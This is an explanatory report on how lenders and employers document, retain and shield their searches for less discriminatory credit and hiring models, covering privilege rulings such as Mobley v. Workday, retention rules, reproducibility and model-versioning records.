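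Some of the justifications address only part of the legal question. One engineer gave the example of a lender explaining that Black applicants have lower credit scores because their observed default rate is higher. Other lenders argue that their practices are standard in the industry. A memo that records only such reasons may be accurate and may explain why the lender uses the model, but it doesn't show whether another model would work as well with a smaller gap. Projected lost profit is a better reason if the lender has calculated it for a specific alternative model.

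There is also a good case for these memos. The lawyer whose bank documented its searches said the bank wouldn't review its models at all if it faced no fair lending risk. Another firm set a budget, trained as many alternatives as the budget allowed, and considered this enough to show "that we could not have done any better". That firm searched widely because it wanted a good record, though others with the same motive only made a show of searching.

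A memo also helps whoever runs the next round check whether an old reason for rejecting a candidate still holds. It would be more useful, and harder to write defensively, if it included the figures for the best rejected candidate, the date the lender set its tolerance and the name of the person who made the decision.

Lenders wrote these memos for examiners who cared about disparate impact, but federal examiners now mostly don't. According to Venable, the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The first person to read a memo critically may now be a plaintiff's lawyer or a state official. A federal examiner might search it for signs that the lender chose a model because of its racial results. The law firm Winthrop warns banks in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate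 Disparate Impact from Regulation B* that a future administration could take a different view and review what they did in the meantime.

### A reason written before the results and one written after a complaint

Suppose a lender's baseline has a KS of 0.50 and an AIR of 0.82. In February, its search produces Candidate M, with a KS of 0.487 and an AIR of 0.91. The lender keeps the baseline, and in September a rejected applicant complains.

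In one version of events, the lender wrote in January that it would accept a loss of up to 2% in KS because a larger loss would push expected defaults above the limit in its agreement with investors. In February, it rejected candidate M for losing 2.6% and recorded that reason. In the other version, the lender wrote nothing until September, when it stated that M's loss would have pushed expected defaults above the investors' limit.

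The reason is the same in both versions and may be true in both. But in January the lender didn't know how M would perform, while in September it knew that any tolerance below 2.6% would exclude M. A plaintiff can therefore argue that the lender chose the September tolerance to get that result.

A rule written in January also lets others check whether the lender followed it. If the lender accepted a 3% loss in March to make its model cheaper to run, the 2% limit looks much less like a real business need. The limit is more believable if the lender rejected every change that caused a loss of more than 2%, including changes unrelated to fairness.

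The January date is evidence that the lender was sincere, but it doesn't show that 2% was the right limit. A court could believe the lender and still find that a KS of 0.487 met the lender's needs. A lender that had allowed no loss for ten years would be consistent, but it would reject almost every alternative.

A dated record showing that the lender set its limit on performance loss before a search becomes less persuasive as searches are repeated. By the fifth round, the lender may know that its least discriminatory candidates usually lose between 2% and 3%, so setting a 2% limit would exclude most of them before the search begins. The lender should therefore record the basis for the limit, such as an agreement with investors, as well as the date.

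A justification memo written in February would fall between the two versions, because the lender would already know M's results but wouldn't yet have a complaint to answer.

### When a rejected candidate becomes the plaintiff's evidence

Candidate M gives a plaintiff the alternative they need, because the lender has already built it, tested it on its own applicants and recorded what it would cost. The plaintiff only has to show that the lender's reason for rejecting it was inadequate.

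Under Title VII, a plaintiff who relies on a less discriminatory alternative must show that the employer refused to adopt it. The record can also help prove that refusal, because an employer will find it hard to deny refusing an alternative that its own files mark as "rejected".

The danger grows when the lender repeats the search, because its original reason for rejecting a model can stop being true. Suppose that a year later, on recent loans, the baseline's KS has fallen to 0.480 and M's to 0.482, while M still has the higher AIR, so M is now better on both measures. If the lender keeps the baseline, its records of the two searches show that it had a more accurate and less discriminatory model and didn't use it. A lender that keeps scoring applicants with its best rejected model will notice the change sooner, but if it does nothing, those scores are further evidence against it.

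These risks give a cautious lawyer some reason to recommend searching less or writing less down. But a plaintiff may still get the lender's data and hire an expert who finds a model like M. The lender would then have no record of its agreement with investors or of any effort to find a better model. If the court required it to prove that no alternative existed, it would have almost no evidence. A lender that finds M and adopts it would not have to explain a decision to reject it.

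### Can a firm keep its record secret?

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called *discovery*. *Attorney-client privilege* lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a lender can refuse to reveal what it told its lawyer about its approval rates, but it can't use the privilege to hide the rates themselves.

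It can be hard to tell whether bias tests are privileged, because engineers run them but lawyers may have requested them. A 2026 order in *Mobley* is the most detailed federal ruling so far on this question, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*. Derek Mobley alleges that he was rejected for every one of the more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday's platform, and that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He and the other plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results of Workday's bias tests.

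Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to produce its bias testing data. She accepted that the data had some "probative value", as Favro reports in *AI Governance*, but held that it was privileged. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report three reasons for her decision: Workday's lawyers had curated the data, its purpose was legal advice rather than business, and Workday had not submitted it to a regulator. District Judge Rita Lin upheld the order on June 24, 2026.

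The applicants had argued that test data are facts, which the privilege doesn't protect. Judge Beeler relied on *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 decision that distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyze them. Those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking. On that view, a lender's 200,000 application files wouldn't be privileged, but a lawyer's selection of three products and four groups to compare might be.

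The applicants also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", showing some test data to an outside auditor and failing to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024. None of these arguments succeeded. The judge found that mentioning the "mere existence" of the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough to give up the privilege.

Workday would have a weaker claim to privilege if it used the test results to defend itself. Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, warns that a company puts the privilege at risk by claiming in court that it tested for bias and found none. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argued in its November 2026 filings that employers made the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. Neither argument depends on Workday's tests. Judge Lin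 is due to hear both on March 9, 2027.

Despite the privilege, the court ordered Workday to produce the workforce reports and compliance documents it prepares for federal agencies. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, and the judge considered the documents relevant to what it knew about possible disparities, Maatman and colleagues report. Routine reports like these can therefore help show what a company knew even when its bias tests stay secret.

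The court also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand. A lender could rarely make that argument about its own application files. A plaintiff might therefore get the raw data and run a new search, even if the lender's candidate models stayed secret.

### Does the privilege cover a routine search?

The *Mobley* order concerned tests for bias, not a search for less discriminatory alternatives, and it doesn't bind other courts. A routine search would be harder to protect because the lender uses the result to choose a model, which is a business purpose. A memo written for examiners has a regulatory purpose, so the privilege is even less likely to cover it.

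Other courts have rejected privilege claims over material produced with AI. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a party argued that a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs reflected requests for legal advice. Favro reports that the court treated it as a business document, even though lawyers had apparently helped develop it. In a criminal case, *United States v. Heppner*, a court refused to protect 31 documents the defendant had generated with a consumer AI application.

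Regular searches make it harder for a lender to keep its records secret. Houston Harbaugh expects that a company's privilege claim will probably fail if it runs bias tests as a compliance routine and claims privilege only after a complaint. A lender might persuade a court that a single review by its lawyers was legal advice, but it would have more trouble arguing that about a search it runs automatically before every monthly update.

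Houston Harbaugh recommends keeping tests done for legal advice separate from those done for regulators. That protects the client but could make the visible record misleading. A lender could run ten tests privately and repeat only the one that made its model look good for the official record. This would be a form of the selective reporting that Black, Gillis and Hall call D-hacking, and a plaintiff would have little chance of discovering it.

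### The self-test privilege in credit law

Credit law has a second privilege, intended to encourage lenders to test themselves. The U.S. Code's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* creates it but leaves the CFPB to define a self-test. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* defines it as a test that meets two conditions:

- the lender designs and uses it specifically to check its compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the CFPB's credit rules;
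- it creates information that the lender could not get from its loan files, application files or other credit records.

The usual example is a lender that sends in fictitious applicants, perhaps in pairs with similar finances but different races, to see how its staff treat them. This test produces new information, whereas a search for alternatives trains models on old loans and scores people who have already applied. The official commentary states that "a statistical analysis of data derived from existing loan files is not privileged".

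Estimating race with BISG probably doesn't change this, because the estimates start from names and addresses in the application files. A lender that surveyed its applicants about their race would create new information, and the privilege might cover the answers and some analysis of them. It is much less clear that the privilege would cover thousands of candidate models the lender trained on its loan files to choose the next version.

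The two privileges also differ in what they require of the lender.

| | Attorney-client privilege | Self-test privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Can it cover an analysis of existing loan files? | Possibly, if lawyers shaped the analysis to give legal advice | No |
| Must the lender correct a likely violation? | No | Yes |
| Can the lender use the results as a defense and still keep them secret? | Generally not | No |
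| Can it apply in a suit under state law alone? | Yes | No |

The self-test privilege is fairer to applicants because it requires lenders to correct problems. If a test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes suitable action, such as changing a policy or offering credit to someone it wrongly rejected. If the privilege did cover searches, it would mostly protect lenders that adopted an alternative after finding a likely violation, not those that refused one. Attorney-client privilege has no such condition, so Workday could keep its results secret without showing that it had fixed any problem.

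Even a valid self-test isn't completely secret. The lender may have to reveal that it ran the test, when it ran it, what it covered and what method it used. If a court later finds a violation, the applicant or an agency can also use the results to argue about the penalty or remedy.

The CFPB's 2026 rule did not change the definition of a self-test. In the regulation's section on self-tests, it revised only the paragraph on who is barred from using the results. Winthrop notes that the rule deleted a phrase about prospective applicants who say a lender discouraged them from applying. The change does not directly affect searches for alternatives.

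The rule may still have narrowed the privilege indirectly. A self-test has to check compliance with the Act or the CFPB's credit rules, and the CFPB now maintains that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact. On that reading, a test for disparate impact isn't a self-test, even if it creates new information. A personal lender now faces the clearest risk of a disparate impact claim under state law, and the privilege doesn't apply in a case filed only under state law. If a court rejects the CFPB's reading, tests for disparate impact could qualify again, but a search that uses only existing loan files still wouldn't.

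Because the Act lets the CFPB define a self-test, a future CFPB could try to extend the privilege to searches without asking Congress. That would make looking for alternatives less risky, but people affected by a lender's refusal to adopt an alternative would lose access to the best evidence of that refusal. The duty to take corrective action would limit that harm.

### California's rule on testing as evidence

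California employers have a reason not to keep their tests secret, because a court applying the state's employment rules can weigh the absence of anti-bias testing as well as its quality. Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace* quotes the rule as covering "evidence, or the lack of evidence" of such efforts. Testing is optional, as CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* points out, but a plaintiff can use an employer's failure to test against it. Bloomberg Government's headline, *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits*, describes the effect well.

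Mayer Brown (2025) calls such testing an "affirmative defense", which overstates what the rule does. An affirmative defense defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. Under California's rule, testing is only one piece of evidence, and it can favor either side. Suppose two employers run tests of the same quality, recency and scope on their current models, and both find that the models select far fewer applicants over 40. One switches to an alternative, and the other does nothing. The second employer's failure to act is evidence against it.

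Good testing also can't protect an employer that overlooked a usable alternative. Under a January 2025 version of California's age discrimination regulation (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 2 § 11076*), a practice justified by business necessity may still be unlawful if an alternative could serve the purpose "equally well with a lesser discriminatory impact".

The rule is hard to combine with the approach that worked for Workday. An employer that withholds its tests as privileged can't easily ask the court for credit for them, and the plaintiff may point to the lack of evidence. An employer that presents a favorable test will probably have to hand over the data behind it, and perhaps its less favorable tests. An employer has to decide early whether to withhold its tests or present them, because withholding worked in *Mobley* for a company whose lawyers had controlled the testing, while a record meant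 for a court needs to include the failures from the start.

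## Why are the records hard to keep when models are updated?

Suppose a lender rejected an applicant in March 2024 and she sues in February 2029. The lender has to establish which version of its model decided her application and which alternatives it knew about at the time. If it updates its model every month, it will have used about 60 versions by the time she sues, and good records of all 60 won't help much if it can't tell which one scored her.

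### What the lender has to store

| What to keep | What the lender can't do without it |
|---|---|
| A version number on every decision | Tell which model scored an applicant |
| Dated copies of the training and test data | Retrain a model or check a reported AIR |
| The code, and the release of each software package | Repeat the steps that produced a result |
| Random seeds, the numbers that fix the software's random choices | Get the same model from the same data and code |
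| Every candidate, with its scores | Show which alternatives it had |
| Each applicant's estimated group probabilities, and the method | Compare AIRs between rounds |
| The cutoff and overlays | Turn scores back into approvals |
| The performance tolerance, with its date and reasons | Explain why a candidate failed |
| The name of whoever approved the version, and the date | Show that someone reviewed the model applicants faced |

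It is hard to keep all nine items matched to the right version while the model, the data and the staff change. Storage space is rarely the problem. If a round trains 2,000 candidates and each one scores 200,000 test applicants, the resulting 400 million scores take up about 1.6 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

### Reviews that finish too late

Suppose a review takes 12 weeks and a new version comes out every month. When the reviewers approve the January version in April, the lender is already using the April version. If the file contains only "model approved" and an April date, a later reader will probably assume the reviewers approved the April version, which none of them had seen. The monitor at Upstart had a similar problem, since its findings described a model the company had already replaced.

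The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validating it, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until it is validated. A lender that relies on this exception should record each use, because a log with an entry every month would show that the lender is in effect operating without a review.

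### Results that nobody can reproduce

Suppose the lender's report gives a candidate's AIR as 0.92, based on 460 approvals among 1,000 Black applicants and 500 among 1,000 white applicants. The lender kept the code and the seeds but later deleted some of the test data. If the deleted records are those of 20 Black applicants whom the candidate approved, a rerun finds 440 approvals among 980 Black applicants, and the AIR is 0.898. The new figure is below the 0.90 threshold, and the lender can no longer prove that the original figure was correct.

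Even with complete data, a lender may not be able to reproduce a model exactly. Computers round off as they add, so the same numbers added in a different order can give a slightly different total. When many processors share the training, that order can vary between runs, and a tiny difference can change where a decision tree splits. A new software release can have the same effect. The lender should therefore save each trained candidate and its scores, as well as the instructions for making it.

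### Measurements that change between rounds

Most lenders have to estimate applicants' race, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), and a change in how they use the estimates can change the adverse impact ratio (AIR) even if nothing else changes.

| Chance of being Black | Chance of being white | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 400 | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 400 | 48% |
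| 10% | 90% | 1,000 | 50% |

In the first round, the lender assigns people to a group only if their probability of belonging to it is at least 80%. Comparing the first row with the last gives an AIR of 0.80. In the second round, the lender counts everyone in proportion to these probabilities, and the AIR is 0.89. Someone who saw only these two figures in the log would think there had been a large improvement, although every applicant got the same decision in both rounds.

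The lender can avoid this by calculating the AIR with both the old and new methods in the round when it switches. It has to do so while it still has applicants' surnames and addresses, which BISG requires.

A change in thresholds is harder to notice. Suppose a lender searches for alternatives only when the AIR is below 0.90, then lowers that trigger to 0.80. A model version with an AIR of 0.92 under the old trigger and one with an AIR of 0.84 under the new trigger would both appear in the log as "no search required". Each entry therefore needs to record the trigger that applied at the time.

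### Models and components that belong to someone else

When several lenders share a model, as Upstart's partners do, each version of the model needs a separate entry for each lender. Which of two models has the higher adverse impact ratio (AIR) can depend on the lender's approval cutoff, so the entry "candidate reduces disparity" might be true for one lender and false for another. A platform with 100 lenders and 12 versions a year would need 1,200 AIRs a year for each protected group, not counting those for candidate models.

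The records are also likely to be split between the lender, which has the cutoff and the decision, and the platform, which has the candidate models. A lender facing a lawsuit may not be able to find out what alternatives existed unless the platform agrees to tell it.

Outside components make records hard to keep because they can change without the lender knowing. Suppose a lender pays a vendor for a language model that reads applicants' bank transactions and labels which deposits are income. The vendor switches to a newer model, which labels payments from delivery and ride-hailing apps as transfers instead of income. The approval rate falls from 46% to 43% for Black applicants and from 50% to 49% for white applicants, so the AIR drops from 0.92 to 0.88. The lender's version number stays the same, and its log has no record of the change.

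The lender is still responsible for the result. Black and colleagues point out that fair lending laws apply to firms that lend directly to consumers but not, for example, to companies that sell credit scores.

### How long must a firm keep its records?

The legal retention periods often end before the risk of a lawsuit does.

| Rules | How long to keep records | Time to bring a claim |
|---|---|---|
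| Federal credit | 25 months after telling the applicant the decision | 5 years from the violation |
| Federal employment | 1 year after the record or the decision, whichever is later | Up to 300 days to file a charge, then 90 days to sue after receiving notice of the right to do so |
| California employment | 4 years | 3 years to file a complaint, then 1 year to sue after a similar notice |
| Colorado automated decisions, from 2027 | 3 years after the decision | No new right to sue |

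The gap is widest in credit. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* lets a lender discard most application records after 25 months, but the CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities* gives applicants five years to sue. The lender in the opening example could delete the applicant's file in April 2026, almost three years before her deadline to sue. It must keep records longer only if it learns of an investigation or enforcement proceeding, or receives notice of a lawsuit. If the Attorney General sues near the end of the five years, applicants get another year from that date, so they could sue almost six years after the decision.

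The mismatch dates from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which extended the time limit for claims from two years to five. BankersOnline's *Keep Consumer Adverse Action for Five Years?* (2012) explained that the CFPB had not changed its retention rule to match, and advised lenders to keep their records for the full five years. That is still good advice, even if the CFPB is right that credit law no longer covers disparate impact. The five-year limit also applies to claims of disparate treatment, and an applicant making one might want to know why the lender preferred one model to another.

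The 25-month rule also covers much less than a search record. The lender has to keep the application and any recorded information used to evaluate it. For automated decisions, the lender can keep just the information it entered into the system, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*. Neither text mentions the model or the candidates the lender rejected. By contrast, a lender that mails out offers of credit must keep the criteria it used to choose who received them.

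The rule for self-tests is the closest thing to a rule on search records. A lender must keep a record of a self-test's scope, method, time period, results and any corrective action for 25 months after it decides what to do about the results. A search that uses only existing loan files isn't a self-test, but the same items would be a reasonable minimum for a search record, kept for five years instead of 25 months.

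Employment record-keeping rules fit the deadlines for filing a charge better. Under the eCFR's *§ 1602.14 Preservation of records made or kept*, an employer must keep hiring records for one year. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide to California employment law, gives the federal deadline for filing a charge as 300 days, so the records will normally still exist when an applicant files on time. Once a charge is filed, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends. The regulation's examples of relevant records include application forms and test papers from everyone who sought the same job. It is less clear whether they include records of a search that the employer ran two years earlier to choose the model that scored those applicants.

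California requires employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Workers have three years to begin a complaint and one more year to sue after they receive a notice (California Civil Rights Department, *Complaint Process* and *Obtain a Right to Sue*). The four years would just cover both periods if a worker began the complaint on the last day and received the notice immediately. If the notice took longer, the deadline for suing would fall after the four years, although the employer would probably know about the complaint by then.

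California narrowed what employers have to keep before it adopted the rules. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, reports that an earlier draft covered all the data used to train the underlying model and applied to companies that sell these systems. The final version appears to cover a system's inputs and outputs, plus any data used to design or customize it for a particular employer. Suppose a vendor trains a hiring model on résumés from many companies, then adjusts it with one retailer's records. The retailer would have to keep the records used for the adjustment and its own applicants' scores, but this rule would not require anyone to keep the original résumés. Without those résumés, nobody could retrain the model or build comparable alternatives.

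Colorado has done the most to link decisions to system versions. In May 2026 it repealed its 2024 AI act and passed a narrower law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). Under the new law, a person who receives an unfavorable decision can ask for the system's name, version number and developer (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). A firm can't answer that request unless it has recorded which version it used for each decision.

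But the Colorado law has large gaps. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticizes it for exempting many of the industries likely to use such systems. Firms must keep the records they need to show compliance, but since the law mainly requires disclosures, those records need not include rejected candidate models. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* notes that people can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. With a version number, they would know which records to ask for.

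### The conflict with privacy

Keeping applicants' data for five years may conflict with privacy rules. California's consumer privacy law, for example, lets people ask businesses to delete their personal information and forbids businesses to keep it longer than reasonably necessary. The law makes an exception for data needed to meet a legal obligation, so a retention rule normally takes priority while it applies. Once the required period ends, the firm has to justify keeping the data by the chance of a lawsuit, which is a weaker reason for holding information on everyone who ever applied. This conflict affects employers more than lenders, because the law exempts most of the information that people give when they apply for a personal loan.

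As a compromise, the lender can delete names and addresses once they are no longer needed, and keep each person's model inputs, scores and group probabilities under a random code. It can then recalculate an old AIR at a new cutoff or score the old applicants with another model. But it can't apply a new method of estimating race, and someone with access to other data might still identify people from an unusual combination of income, employer and location.

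Race estimates need extra care. The CFPB lets lenders keep information on prohibited characteristics that they were required to obtain to monitor compliance with federal or state law, but lenders generally may not use it to evaluate applications. It is safer to store the estimates apart from the application files and restrict who can open them.

### A log of three versions

Suppose the lender in the opening example has run three rounds. It measures performance with KS and sets its tolerance as a percentage drop from the baseline's KS.

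| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version in use from | January 2024 | September 2024 | May 2025 |
| Baseline KS | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| Baseline AIR | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Tolerance | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Best candidate | A | B | C |
| Candidate's KS | 0.490 | 0.475 | 0.487 |
| Loss of KS | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Candidate's AIR | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Decision | Keep baseline | Keep baseline | Adopt C |

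Each decision followed the tolerance in force at the time. But candidate A, which the lender rejected in the first round for losing 2.0%, would have qualified under the third round's 3% limit. A was also closer to its baseline than C, which the lender adopted.

If version 1 and A would each have approved half of white applicants, version 1 would have approved 41% of Black applicants and A 45.5%. With 1,000 Black applicants a month, the lender would have approved about 360 more of them over the eight months it used version 1 if it had used A instead.

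The applicant from March 2024 can argue that the lender never needed the 1% limit, since it later accepted a loss of 2.6%. The lender's best answer is that its business changed. For example, it might have been selling its loans in early 2024 to investors who would pay much less if defaults rose slightly, and keeping the loans itself by 2025. If its business didn't change, the applicant has the better argument.

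Whether the lender can answer at all depends on what records it kept. Suppose the incomplete log contains only each version's name and start date, the decision, and the current tolerance.

| Question | With the complete log | With the incomplete log |
|---|---|---|
| Which version rejected her? | Version 1, as marked on her application | Probably version 1, judging by the date |
| Did the lender know of an alternative? | Yes, candidate A | It can say only that it kept the baseline |
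| Why didn't it use A? | A lost 2.0% of KS, and the limit was 1% | It can't say, and the only limit on file is 3% |
| Why did the limit change? | It can give the reason written in 2025 | It can't show that the limit changed |
| Would A have approved her? | It can score her application with A | It can't tell |

The complete log may help the applicant more than the lender, because it can prove that A, a model the lender had already built, would have approved her. But out of every 1,000 Black applicants, version 1 rejected 590 and A would have rejected 545, so A may well have made no difference for most of the people version 1 rejected. Only the complete log lets the lender show which applicants A would also have rejected, which could greatly reduce what it owes if many applicants sue together.

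The lender can't tell from the log whether A would have been a better choice than C in 2025, because it measured A on 2024 applicants. It would know only if it had kept scoring new applicants with A.

### Which tools help?

A *model registry* is a database that gives each trained model an identifier and stores its settings, results and approvals. If the lending software copies the identifier onto every decision, the lender can look up which version scored an applicant. The registry can also store a *hash*, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. A registry is probably the most useful tool for the money, but only if the lender also registers rejected candidates such as A, which a registry of deployed models would omit.

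*Data lineage* tools record where each dataset came from and what the lender did to it. If the lender discovers that an income field was wrong for all of June, these tools can identify every version and candidate trained on the bad data. They cannot recover data the lender has deleted, and they do not record changes made inside a vendor's system.

A *frozen test set* is a fixed group of past applicants that every new version of the model scores. Because the applicants stay the same, any difference in results comes from the model or its components. If the lender also runs the set through the current version every night, it can catch a vendor's unannounced change by the next morning. If the set included applicants with app payments, some scores would have changed as soon as the language model stopped counting those payments as income.

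The lender still needs new applicants to choose among candidate models. The frozen set also ages, so the AIR may stay stable on applicants from 2024 while falling among applicants in 2029. Comparing the old and new models on current applicants, as Ceross and Zhu did, avoids this problem, but the lender has to keep the old model working, along with any outside components it needs.

Contracts can fill some of the gaps that software leaves. A lender can ask a vendor to announce changes in advance, keep one version available for a fixed period, preserve records for at least five years and provide them in a lawsuit, though a small lender may have little power to insist. Under any contract, the lender can protect itself by storing the vendor's output for each applicant. If it has the language model's income labels on file, it can still explain an old decision after the vendor retires the version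 that produced them.

### What bank regulators now expect

Federal bank regulators weakened their guidance on model records in April 2026. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the model risk guidance they had used since 2011, which banks and their service providers had relied on heavily.

In 2011 the regulators told banks to keep an inventory that included recently retired models, and to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand it. The Federal Reserve's 2026 text describes an inventory of models "under development or in use" as common industry practice. It also says that adequate documentation helps a bank keep operating and track recommendations, responses and exceptions. A lawsuit over an old decision will usually concern a retired version of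 a model, and the new description of the inventory doesn't include retired models.

Banks also face little pressure to follow the new guidance. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, such as the vendor's language model in the earlier example. It also excludes simple rule-based processes, which might include a minimum-income overlay, even though such a rule can lower the AIR as much as a new model can.

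Under the guidance, banks should understand how a vendor's model works, monitor its results, and document and justify any changes they make to customize it, even if the vendor won't share its code or data. A bank that followed this advice would have some of the records needed for a search. But the guidance defines model risk by its possible financial consequences, so a bank could follow all of it and still keep no record of group estimates or less discriminatory candidates.

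The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 2011 guidance and the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had directly addressed less discriminatory alternatives. Relman Colfax had cited the 1997 guidance for the principle that a scoring system may be illegal if the lender could instead use a comparably predictive variable with a less discriminatory result.

Examiners have nevertheless begun to ask more about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators were raising it in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Examiners can request documents while a model version is still in use,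 when a bank can fill gaps in its records far more easily than five years later.
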